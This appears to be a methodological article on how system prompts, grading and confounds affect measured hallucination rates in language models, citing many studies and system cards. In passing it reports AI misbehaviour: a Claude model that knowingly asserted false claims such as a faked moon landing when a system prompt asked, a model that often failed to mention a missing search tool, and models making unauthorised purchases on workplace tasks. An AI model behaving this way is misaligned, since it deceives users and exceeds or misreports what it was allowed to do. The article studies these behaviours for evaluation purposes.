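A tester cannot calibrate the grader once and apply the result to both prompts unless the grader's error rates are the same under both. If the tester in the example used the average specificity of 0.94 for both prompts, the corrected rates would be 16.4% and 23.6%, and the false difference would grow from 6.4 points to 7.2.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a far worse case when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate under one grader's raw labels and 33.0 points less accurate after a correction with shared calibration. Separate calibration moved the estimate close to zero, but the interval was more than 100 points wide. The grader was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong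 ones, so its labels gave the correction almost no usable information.

Even a decent grader needs a fair number of human labels. Crayton applied the correction to the comparison that had shown an 11.3-point effect, correcting each prompt separately with 48 calibration answers. The corrected effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

### Prompts that change the form of an answer

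Graders are likely to err at different rates when two prompts produce answers that look different. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, studied an extreme case. They wrote five variants of each of 150 queries, keeping the content the same, and gave them to five compact models at temperature zero. When a query asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered the reworded versions in conversational prose. About 22% of the responses to these variants contained the correct label as a whole word, and about 78% fell outside the permitted answers.

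Exact match marks all such prose as wrong, even where it expresses the right answer. The 78% also includes responses that failed to answer the question, so it does not measure grading error alone. Task type predicted the collapse better than model choice did. Liu and Meng reworded queries, but a system prompt that encourages a model to explain itself could plausibly have the same effect, and a tester using exact match would record it as a rise in false answers. Their models were small ones from 2025, and stronger models may keep to a format more reliably.

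Long answers can also cause a language model grader to miss correct results. *Grading the Grader* (2026) tested graders on 153 data-analysis tasks, and people judged the result to be right in 72 of them. When the system under test received a nudge after its first response, a lenient model grader recognised 97% of the right results. Without the nudge it recognised 35%, mostly because the first responses were so wordy that it couldn't find a single number to compare.

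Hedged answers are even harder to grade because the rules differ. Suppose the right year is 1921 and a model replies "It was probably 1923, but I'm not sure". The annotation guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, count an incorrect answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not as a hallucination. The grading prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* would mark it incorrect, since it attempts an answer but doesn't include the right one. A system prompt that made a model add "probably" to every answer, and changed nothing else, could therefore reduce its hallucination rate to zero under the competition's rule without changing it under the other.

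Either rule is defensible. Counting only what a model presents as fact fits the usual meaning of hallucination, but it requires deciding how much doubt is enough, which graders find difficult. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a model grade each response ten times, then read the responses whose labels varied most. One response said that a television series never states how long a character had worked in his department, only that it was a very long time. The reference answer was seven years. The grader was inconsistent about whether this response was an attempted answer, which matters for any rate that separates abstentions from false answers.

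Partly correct answers cause similar problems. Haas and colleagues found that the grader gave no clear verdict on an answer of 180 stars per hour when the reference was 200, and they rewrote its instructions to specify an acceptable range for numbers. The *HalluScore* (2026) guidelines have annotators label an answer as free of hallucination even if part of it is inaccurate, provided the rest is free of hallucination, and record the inaccurate part separately. A claim-by-claim grader would count that part against the model. If a treatment prompt makes answers longer, and so more likely to contain an inaccurate detail, the two methods could give different results on whether the prompt did any harm.

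### Hiding the prompt and checking each one

A tester can remove some of this bias by hiding from the grader which system prompt produced each answer. To do this, the tester deletes the system prompt and any label that identifies it, shuffles the answers from both prompts together and has them all graded with the same instructions. The model grader in *TPBench* was given only the reference and the answer, not the method that had produced it. Crayton's raters didn't know the hypotheses or the automatic grader's labels.

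Hiding which system prompt produced an answer prevents a grader from favouring the prompt it expects to win, but the answer's style can still reveal the prompt. For example, an answer that begins "I am not certain" reveals the cautious prompt. A grader that misreads hedging will also do so whether or not it knows which prompt was used.

People need to label a random sample of answers from each prompt so that the tester can calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each one. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of how much chat history to give a model, reports that its grader agreed with two people on 92.9% and 90.6% of a random sample. On the full set of answers they reviewed, agreement fell to 86.6% and 87.9%. Difficult answers help show how a grader fails, but they don't show how often it fails in the whole test.

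To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the example, between specificities of 0.98 and 0.90, people would have to label about 140 answers per prompt that are not hallucinations, which means about 175 randomly chosen answers if the true hallucination rate is 20%. Using the same questions for both prompts also lets the tester calculate the prompt effect from the human labels alone and compare it with the grader's figure for the same answers. If the two differ by more than chance allows, the tester should report the human figure, or repair the grader and rerun it on every answer from both prompts.

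## How much do system prompts change the rate?

In experiments, the effect of system prompts and similar instructions on hallucination rates has ranged from no detectable change to a drop of more than 40 percentage points. The largest drops came from telling models to abstain when they lacked evidence, on tests where most questions had no supported answer. Asking for short answers, however, made many models more likely to repeat falsehoods.

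### Asking for short answers

Developers often ask chatbots for brief replies, which are cheaper to generate and quicker to read. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested whether brevity affects truthfulness by giving 17 models neutral and short-answer prompts in *Phare*, a set of safety tests from the company Giskard. They collected satirical and misleading content from sites such as The Onion, wrote questions about it in English, French and Spanish, and checked whether the models repeated the satire as fact. In their example of a failure, a model is asked which country plans to send elite units to France if a certain party wins the elections, and it names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders.

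Each group of prompts had four versions:

| Neutral | Short |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | Helpful assistant, answering "in a concise manner" |
| Helpful assistant, answering the user's questions | Helpful assistant, answering "in a few words" |
| "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user" | The same task, done "briefly" |
| Expert, answering from its own knowledge | The same expert, answering "in a short manner" |

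Using several versions makes the result less dependent on any one phrase. But the groups differ in more than brevity, since one neutral version has no system prompt and the last short version puts its instruction in a user message.

The system prompts that asked for brevity lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The drop was statistically significant in 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and all three Claude models, but not in GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen 2.5 Max. In a separate test, the same models had to reject false claims, and their accuracy fell by up to 15% when the user sounded confident, which is apparently about as harmful as the effect of asking for brevity.

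The short prompts may have affected the other six models too, because the test could detect only fairly large changes. Le Jeune and colleagues compared about 446 responses under short prompts with about 430 under neutral ones, using a chi-squared test that treats the two groups as independent samples. If a model resists half of the questions, the gap must be about 7 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, and slightly more after their correction for testing many models. DeepSeek V3 was just outside the significant group (p = 0.15) and its later version was inside it (p = 0.015), which is weak evidence that the two versions respond differently.

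A hallucination rate also can't be derived from resistance to misinformation, because Phare's three model graders accept any response, including an abstention, that doesn't present the satire as fact. Their instructions include a satirical item in which yoga is the second most common cause of death in the United States. A model that answered "car accidents" would pass, although that is also false.

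Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the explanation a model needs to reject false content. Another example in the grading instructions asks for the name of the first canine president of the United States. A model that has to reply in a few words may supply a name because the question calls for one. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a question about someone's year of birth, where one number is a complete answer. The significance tests cover only the satirical questions, so brevity may have a smaller effect, or none, on ordinary factual questions.

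Grading could account for part of the gap. People agreed with the graders on 94.9% of 99 responses, but Le Jeune and colleagues report this figure only for all the prompts together, so we can't tell from it whether the graders were stricter with terse responses.

A more detailed system prompt had mixed effects in Phare's tests of tool use, where a model fills in the parameters of a software command from a user's request. The prompt gave formatting rules and allowed the model to refuse or ask for missing information. On the public questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse with this prompt than with no system prompt. On a larger set that included private questions, some models improved and others got worse. Any kind of incorrect command lowers the score, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a model invented more values.

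### Telling the model to abstain

An instruction to abstain targets false answers directly. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three OpenAI models 50 questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a system prompt telling them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Ten questions came with enough context to answer them. For the other 40, the correct response was to abstain, because the answer was missing or two sources contradicted each other. Ten of those 40 also included a demand for a confident answer.

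The figures below are shares of all 50 questions.

| Model | False answers, ordinary prompt | False answers, with instruction | Abstentions, ordinary prompt | Abstentions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 42% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 30% | 76% |

These reductions are too large to be due to chance, but the mix of questions favors abstention. Hintsanen counts a correct abstention as accurate, so a program that replied "ABSTAIN" to every question would have an accuracy of 80%, compared with 62% for GPT-4o-mini with the ordinary prompt.

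Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave 19 false answers. Ten of them were on the ten questions with contradictory sources, where it picked a side every time. With the instruction, it abstained on all ten.

The instruction also made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o abstain on one of the ten answerable questions, or 10%, with a 95% interval for the true share from below 1% to about 45%. Even so, withholding 10% of correct answers could outweigh the benefit in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 customer questions had no supported answer and GPT-4o-mini behaved as it did in the test, the instruction would prevent about 24 false answers and withhold 95 correct ones.

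Hintsanen's follow-up used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and supplied no context. With the instruction, the hallucination rate fell from 100% to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and from 100% to 38% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The 100% baseline is mostly a product of the scoring. A response counted as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain", which a model has little reason to write unless a prompt asks for it. This rule counted both "I don't know" and correct answers from memory as hallucinations. The follow-up is more useful for comparing models under the same instruction, since GPT-3.5-turbo still answered 38 questions while the other two answered none.

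Hintsanen mainly proposes adding a separate program that blocks poorly supported responses. The program scores each response on how well repeated attempts agree, how stable the response is when the question is reworded, and how many of its words appear in the context. On its own, the program left hallucination rates of 18% to 24% on the 50 questions. When the program and the instruction were combined, the instruction was responsible for nearly all of the reduction. Adding the program lowered only GPT-3.5-turbo's rate, from 6% to 4%, and the combined system needed about 22 model calls per question.

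Hintsanen tested a single wording of the instruction and acknowledges that another wording might work differently. The test was also small. Even with no false answers on 40 questions that called for abstention, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

### When the supplied documents are wrong

Many chatbots search for documents and pass them to the model along with the user's question. An instruction to abstain can help if the search finds nothing useful, but the search may instead return a document that contains a convincing falsehood. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared the two cases using three small open models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters).

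The models received five passages with each question. In one version, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, Setiawan altered one passage to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. The altered passage still read fluently, and none of the other four contained the correct answer. This kind of edit worked for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

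The baseline system prompt told the models to use only the supplied passages. The treatment added a rule to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information, and a further variant told the models to reason about whether the passages were sufficient before deciding. Setiawan put the rule in the user message and left the system prompt unchanged, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about system prompts.

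The table gives the share of questions that the models answered, averaged over the three models and two question sets.

| Passages | Baseline | With abstention rule | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer missing | 6.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Misleading | 58.2% | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| Supportive | 91.7% | 79.3% | 78.5% |

In the first two rows, every answer counts as a failure, even a correct one. With the rule in place, 63% of the answers to misleading passages repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were correct.

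The rule fails here because it instructs the model to judge whether the passages contain enough information, and a misleading passage does contain an answer. Hintsanen's test gave the models two sources that disagreed. Setiawan's models had no conflicting passage, so they could detect the error only from what they had learned in training or from something odd in the text. They were also smaller, which may explain some of the difference.

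Whether these answers are hallucinations depends on the definition. An answer that names Anne Archer is false, but it agrees with the supplied document, so Bang and colleagues would not call it an intrinsic hallucination. The model has also followed the instruction to use only the passages. A tester who wants models to resist false documents might need to remove that instruction or tell the models to check the passages against what they already know.

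The effect varied widely between models. On one question set, the rule reduced Phi-4-mini's rate of answering misleading passages from 81.7% to 43.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 82.7% to 74.3%. Averaging the two results would hide this difference.

The rule could make little difference when the answer was missing, because Llama and Qwen answered fewer than 4% of these questions without it. Even with the baseline prompt, the required output format included a field where the model wrote "answer" or "abstain". As in the earlier experiment with an "Unknown" option, a visible way to abstain may have been enough to change the models' behaviour.

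The rule also removed some correct answers. With supportive passages, it turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 45.8% of those answers had been correct. The other 54.2% had been wrong, compared with about 43% of all baseline answers to these questions, so the models chose when to abstain only somewhat better than chance. Setiawan graded by exact match, which rejects some correct answers, so the rule may have removed more correct answers than these figures show.

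To catch more of the planted falsehoods, Setiawan also asked each model the question without any passages and made the system abstain if the model was confident and its answers with and without the passages conflicted. This cut the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3%, but the system also abstained on about half of the supported questions that the models had answered correctly under the abstention rule alone.

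Some of the altered passages were implausible, such as one in which a brewery replaced the Dutch Empire. Setiawan checked 200 edits and judged 13% of them implausible. The average answer rate on the plausible edits in that sample was about one point higher than on the full set, so the implausible edits don't explain the main result.

### Announcing the cost of a mistake

An instruction to abstain when unsure doesn't specify how unsure the model should be. SimpleQA doesn't specify this either. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, describes an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and doesn't attempt those where it lacks confidence. An *open rubric* addresses this by telling the model in the prompt how the tester will score correct answers, false answers and abstentions, while a *closed rubric* gives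 the model only the question.

Kalai and colleagues designed an experiment to compare the two on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Their code repository, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists four models: Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4.1 grades the answers. A false answer loses 0, 1, 3 or 9 points, equivalent to confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

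With the closed rubric, the researchers can rescore one set of answers at each penalty, so the hallucination rate stays the same. With the open rubric, the model can respond to the penalty by abstaining more.

Suppose a model's confidence in each answer exactly matches its chance of being right, which is 95% on 400 questions, 60% on another 300 and 20% on the remaining 300. With the closed rubric, it answers all 1,000 questions and gives 620 correct answers and 380 false ones on average.

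| Penalty | Correct (open) | False (open) | Abstained (open) | Score (open) | Score (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 620 | 380 | 0 | 620 | 620 |
| 1 | 560 | 140 | 300 | 420 | 240 |
| 3 | 380 | 20 | 600 | 320 | −520 |
| 9 | 380 | 20 | 600 | 200 | −2,800 |

The hallucination rate over all questions falls from 38% to 14% and then to 2%. Raising the penalty from 3 to 9 changes nothing, because the remaining answers have a 95% chance of being right and are still worth giving.

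A real model can only roughly estimate its chance of answering correctly. Abstaining on 300 questions at random would also lower its hallucination rate, to about 27%, but with a one-point penalty it would score 168, less than the 240 it would get by ignoring the rubric. The score therefore helps to distinguish a model that abstains on questions it would probably get wrong from one that simply abstains more often.

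The version with a penalty of 0 is a useful baseline because it also describes a scoring system but gives the model no reason to abstain. If false answers drop sharply when the penalty rises from 0 to 9, the presence of scoring rules can't be the cause.

The design also includes a way to reduce hallucinations without changing the instructions. The program asks the model each question twice and replaces the response with "I don't know" if the two answers are inconsistent. This would catch many guesses like the three different birthdays that DeepSeek gave Kalai, but not a false answer that the model gives every time.

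### Giving the model a role

Many system prompts begin by assigning a role, such as "helpful assistant" or "expert". *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 roles on four model families with 2,410 factual questions. Adding a role did not improve accuracy.

The choice of role still changed some answers. Zheng and colleagues found that picking the best role for each question in hindsight improved accuracy considerably, but their methods for predicting the best role often did no better than random selection. A large gain in hindsight is unsurprising with 162 roles to choose from. If each role independently had a 5% chance of answering a difficult question correctly, at least one almost certainly would.

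Accuracy is only indirect evidence about hallucination, because a role that made a model admit ignorance more often could turn false answers into abstentions without changing accuracy. Phare doesn't show whether a role changes the hallucination rate in later models, because Le Jeune and colleagues used an expert role in both their neutral and their short prompts.

### Comparing the effects

Instructions to abstain reduced false answers in both experiments, but by very different amounts. Asking for brevity made models more likely to repeat misinformation, and assigning a role did not generally improve accuracy.

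| Instruction | What the researchers measured | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain if evidence is insufficient (Hintsanen) | False answers over all questions | Down 30 to 44 points |
| Abstain if the passages lack the answer (Setiawan), answer missing | Answers over these questions | Down 6 points on average |
| The same rule, misleading passages | Answers over these questions | Down 17 points on average |
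| Answer briefly (Le Jeune and colleagues) | Resistance to satirical misinformation | Down by up to 20% |
| Adopt a role (Zheng and colleagues) | Accuracy on factual questions | No overall improvement |

These figures are not a ranking of the instructions by strength, partly because their denominators differ. Hintsanen's denominator includes ten answerable questions. Counting only the 40 questions that called for abstention would change GPT-4o-mini's drop from 38 points to about 48.

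The baselines differ even more. Setiawan's rule lowered the rate by 6 points when the answer was missing, which eliminated about 95% of the failures. With misleading passages it lowered the rate by 17 points, which eliminated fewer than a third of them. A tester who compares only percentage points would conclude that the rule works better on misleading passages, where it leaves far more failures.

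Cautious prompts may have much less to correct in newer models. On AA-Omniscience, no prompt could lower Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate by more than 4 points, though Claude Fable 5.1 has far more room for improvement.

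## What else changes when the system prompt changes?

People usually rewrite a system prompt to change one thing, such as how cautious the model is. But the new prompt can also differ in length, tone and vocabulary, and it may imply a different format for the answer. Any of these differences could affect the hallucination rate.

*AbstentionBench* tested a system prompt that describes when a model should abstain, and found that it could raise abstention without significantly reducing answers to questions the model should answer. The prompt also says that the model has no tools or internet access, that its knowledge was last updated in December 2023, that it can provide only information it was trained on, and that it does not use offensive language. The descriptions of when to abstain probably caused most of the increase, but the stated cutoff also gives the model a reason to decline a question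 about 2024. Comparing results with and without the whole prompt can't separate these two effects.

### One instruction, many wordings

Statisticians who study cause and effect call a treatment that changes several things at once a *compound treatment*. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, apply the idea to prompts. To test whether a patient's gender affects a model's diagnosis, a researcher can edit the line that states the gender or replace the pronouns throughout the case description. Both edits change the patient's gender, but they change different words, and the model may respond to the words as well as to the gender.

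*Treatment variation irrelevance* is the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. If it is false, "the effect of gender" depends on which edit the researcher made.

The measured effect of asking for caution also depends on the wording. For example, a model might give 300 false answers per 1,000 questions under a neutral prompt, 180 under "Answer only if you are certain", 230 under "Say so when you do not know" and 290 under "Avoid guessing". The average drop across the three cautious prompts would be about 67, but it would be 95 if the tester hadn't thought of the third. Adding more questions would make each figure more precise, but it wouldn't settle which drop is the effect of asking for caution.

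Yang and colleagues take three remedies from the statistical literature. A researcher can specify the treatment so tightly that the remaining variation doesn't matter, test several wordings and show that the effect is stable, or work out when an average over wordings is meaningful. A company that will deploy one exact prompt only needs to measure the difference between that prompt and the old one, which is well defined, but a researcher who claims that *caution* reduces hallucinations needs evidence from more than one wording.

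### Willingness to answer

The most important confound is how readily the model answers at all. In the running example, the cautious prompt cuts false answers from 300 to 180. Suppose the full counts are now as follows:

| | Baseline prompt | Treatment prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 440 | −60 |
| False | 300 | 180 | −120 |
| Abstained | 200 | 380 | +180 |
| False answers over all questions | 30.0% | 18.0% | −12.0 points |
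| False answers over attempted answers | 37.5% | 29.0% | −8.5 points |

The model abstained 180 more times. If it had picked those 180 at random from its 800 attempted answers, 37.5% of them would have been false, so it would have removed about 68 false answers and 112 correct ones. Instead, it removed 120 false answers and 60 correct ones. With random picks, the number of false answers removed would typically differ from 68 by about six, so the model was clearly selecting answers that were more likely to be wrong.

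Abstaining at random would still have lowered the rate over all questions from 30% to about 23%, so more than half of the 12-point drop didn't require the model to judge which answers were doubtful. The model also hasn't learned new facts, since it gives fewer correct answers than before.

The prompt removes two false answers for every correct one it also removes, so it improves the total score if the penalty for a false answer is more than half the credit for a correct one.

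These are net changes, so the loss of 60 correct answers could mean that 60 questions went from correct to abstained, or that 90 did and 30 others became correct. To check, the tester can cross-tabulate each question's results under the two prompts and look separately at the questions the model attempted under both. If accuracy rises on those, the prompt has done more than encourage abstention.

### Answer length and the number of claims

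A prompt that makes a model write more gives each response more chances to contain a false claim. In OpenAI's tests of an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, about 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, according to the technology site Aigazine.

The short-answer prompts in Phare made many models more likely to repeat misinformation, so shorter responses are not always safer. The tester should therefore record how many claims each response contains and report both the share of claims that are false and the share of responses with at least one false claim.

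Another option is to adjust the score for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for HealthBench, a test of health advice that can reward longer answers. Scores for 2,000-character answers stay the same, longer answers lose 2.99 points per extra 500 characters, and shorter ones gain points at the same rate. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment, but Sol leads by 57.0 to 56.5 afterwards because its answers are about a quarter shorter.

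HealthBench scores are not hallucination rates, but a similar adjustment for answer length could reverse a comparison between two prompts. If a cautious prompt works partly by making the model leave out doubtful details, the adjustment could also remove a real effect that benefits users. The adjusted figure helps test whether the prompt does anything beyond shortening the answer, but a user would get the unadjusted result.

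### Output format

Some prompts list the permitted answers or supply a phrase for abstaining, which alone can change the results. In an earlier experiment, offering an "Unknown" option led models to abstain on questions they could often answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* reports a similar effect when researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated random word, which suggests that an extra option matters even when it doesn't express ignorance.

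The researchers also found correct answers in the models' written reasoning and in the activity of their middle layers. They conclude that the models switch to abstaining late, after arriving at an answer. Larger models showed less of this switching, so the format may matter less for the strongest current systems.

Format can also affect the hallucination count by changing how the grader scores answers. In Hintsanen's follow-up test, for example, only one of the two prompts told the model which word would count as an abstention.

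A tester can check for both problems by giving the two prompts the same format instructions. In the running example, a second baseline could read:

> You are a helpful assistant. Answer the user's question. You may say you do not know.

If false answers fall from 300 to 200 under this prompt, permission to abstain accounts for 100 of the original drop of 120, and the demand for certainty added only 20. If they stay near 300, permission alone had little effect.

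### Prompt length

The treatment prompt in the example is seven words longer than the baseline, and extra text might move the rate whatever it says.

As a control, Yang and colleagues put a fixed, off-topic sentence in front of the original prompt and measure how much the answers change. The tester in the example could add "The office has a blue front door" to the baseline to make the two prompts equally long. If the padded baseline gives about 300 false answers, length probably doesn't explain the drop to 180.

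An irrelevant sentence may still affect a model's answers by suggesting a particular setting. Using several different sentences reduces the risk that one with an odd effect will skew the results. The tester should also match length in tokens rather than words, since models split the same text into tokens differently.

### Reasoning effort

Most leading models can write out reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. The system prompt might also affect the amount. "Answer only if you are certain" could lead a model to check its answer at length, while a request to be quick could shorten its reasoning. Any change in the hallucination rate would then come partly from the change in the amount of reasoning, and more reasoning takes more time and money.

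The reasoning setting can greatly affect a comparison between models. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than Sol, and that the improvement is particularly large at very low reasoning settings. A test run only at high settings would show a smaller gap.

Companies can also choose which setting to report. Forlini quotes a disclaimer from Astra's launch announcement: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." In one version of the announcement, Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

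When comparing prompts, the tester should fix the reasoning-effort setting and record how many reasoning tokens the model uses on each question. If the model reasons for longer under the treatment prompt, the tester can rerun the baseline at a higher setting until both use about the same number of tokens. If the treatment prompt still produces fewer false answers, longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the reduction.

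### Search tools

Web search lets a model look up facts instead of recalling them, and it halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in tests by Fan and colleagues. A cautious prompt could lower the rate by making the model search more often, even if the model judged its own knowledge no better than before. Conversely, the *AbstentionBench* prompt includes the sentence "You do not have tools enabled", which might make a model less likely to use a working search tool.

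Prompts can also lead a model to expect a tool that is missing. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a task that normally needs search, without the search tool, and counting how often the final message fails to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. If a system prompt mentions search but the test environment doesn't provide it, the missing tool alone may explain a rise in unsupported answers.

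The simplest check is to switch search off under both prompts. This makes the test less realistic for a product that uses search, so the tester may also want to run both prompts with search on and report the number of searches per question.

### The same prompt in different models

Two models may receive and use the same system prompt differently, so giving it to both may not avoid all these problems when comparing them.

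A model may already have instructions that the tester didn't write. In *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, the software developer Simon Willison describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API in August 2025. It answered correctly, so something had supplied the date. When he added his own system prompt, "speak french", GPT-5 gave the date in French, so his prompt had evidently been added to a hidden one without replacing it. A leaked text that Willison thought was probably the hidden prompt, though he couldn't confirm it, also set a default answer length of 3 on a scale of 10. If that text was the hidden prompt, a tester who gave GPT-5 a one-line neutral prompt was also unknowingly asking it for fairly short answers.

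Default system prompts may also contain facts. Willison quotes a passage from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 about the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, which happened after Opus 5's training data ended. In the chat product, a question about the suspension would test whether Opus 5 can use its system prompt, but through the API, without that passage, the same question would test whether it abstains when it can't know the answer.

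Sometimes a different model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when safety filters flagged a prompt meant for Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead in Anthropic's own apps. The same switch happened in the company's coding tool, where only a separate log recorded it. The programming interface returned a refusal unless the tester had enabled a fallback. A tester who overlooked this could attribute Opus 4.8's mistakes to Fable 5 in the apps or coding tool, and count refusals from the programming interface as Fable 5 abstaining.

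The effect of an instruction also depends on how the model was trained. OpenAI tested four models on workplace tasks with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the policy had much less to correct, and the small drop doesn't mean that Astra ignores it. Similarly, a cautious prompt would have much less to correct in a model that already abstains when unsure.

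Models can also differ in how readily they follow a system prompt that conflicts with what they know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models because it was more willing to follow system prompts asking for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but judged them low in harm. A grader that checked only the output would record these claims as hallucinations, although the model was following an instruction rather than making a factual mistake.

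Models differ in how readily they answer under any prompt. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 15th for avoiding hallucinations. Testers should therefore compare each model with its own baseline. Even then, a larger drop in one model's hallucination rate wouldn't show that it understands the instruction better.

### What developers disclose about their tests

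Readers can check for these confounds only if developers publish the conditions of their tests. The hallucination sections of two system cards from September 2026 do so unevenly:

| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | Public questions from AA-Omniscience | Private ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors |
| What the section reports | Correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions | Responses with any error, and responses repeating the flagged error |
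| Search tools | None | Not stated |
| System prompt | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic reports enough detail to explain why the results changed. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI's two measures can't reveal this kind of trade-off, because a model could lower both by abstaining more.

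The choice of questions also affects the score. In Anthropic's result, Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 57. Fable 5.1, the same underlying model, scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, which no longer uses the published questions. Differences in prompts, settings or safeguards might also contribute to the gap.

OpenAI gives hallucinations about one page of a card more than 70 pages long. It warns that the conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. It is more specific about prompts in other sections. It says that it ran its deception tests without the standard developer prompt, which its products include to discourage deception, and that the HealthBench prompts don't give models the details of the length penalty. With similar detail in the hallucination section, readers would know whether Astra had instructions to abstain when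 unsure.

The missing system prompts matter because both companies report that instructions change their models' behaviour. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products, but Anthropic doesn't state in the hallucination section whether it used one of them in the test.

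Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a score reflects the specific model version, its time and computing limits, the software around it and the grading setup. He wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. Outsiders can partly make up for missing details about Anthropic's test by running its public questions under several system prompts, but they can't do this with OpenAI's conversations, which are private.

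## How far does the rate move when only the wording changes?

Rewording a prompt without changing what it asks for may leave the number of false answers the same but change which questions the model answers falsely. In this invented example, a model attempts ten factual questions under two wordings of one neutral prompt. C marks a correct answer and F a false one.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
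|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | F | F | F | F | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Wording B | C | C | F | F | F | F | C | C | C | C |

The hallucination rate is 40% under both wordings, but the grades differ on four of the ten questions. Questions 1 and 2 went from false to correct, and 5 and 6 from correct to false. Suppose question 3 asks for a birthday, and the model answers 3 July under one wording and 15 June under the other, both wrong. The *flip rate*, the share of questions on which a model's answer changes between two prompts, would then be 50%, because it counts question 3 even though the grade stayed the same.

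Suppose that under a new wording the model starts giving false answers to $b$ of $n$ questions and stops giving them to $d$ others. The hallucination rate changes by $(b-d)/n$, while the share of questions that switch is $(b+d)/n$. When switches in both directions are equally likely, they mostly cancel. If 200 of 1,000 questions switch in random directions, $b$ and $d$ typically differ by about $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ questions, so the rate moves by only about 1.4 percentage points.

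### Counting the questions that change

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) measured both quantities for 16 open models on eight sets of questions. It uses the term *prompt multiplicity* for cases where prompts with similar overall accuracy lead a model to different answers on individual questions. All the questions were multiple choice and the models had to pick an option, so the share of false answers was 100% minus accuracy.

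Their first measure, *ambiguity*, is the share of questions on which at least two prompts produce different answers:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\left[a_{ik}\neq a_{jk}\right]$$

Here $a_{ik}$ is the model's answer to question $k$ under prompt $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Their second measure, *self-consistency*, is the probability that two prompts drawn at random produce the same answer to a single question.

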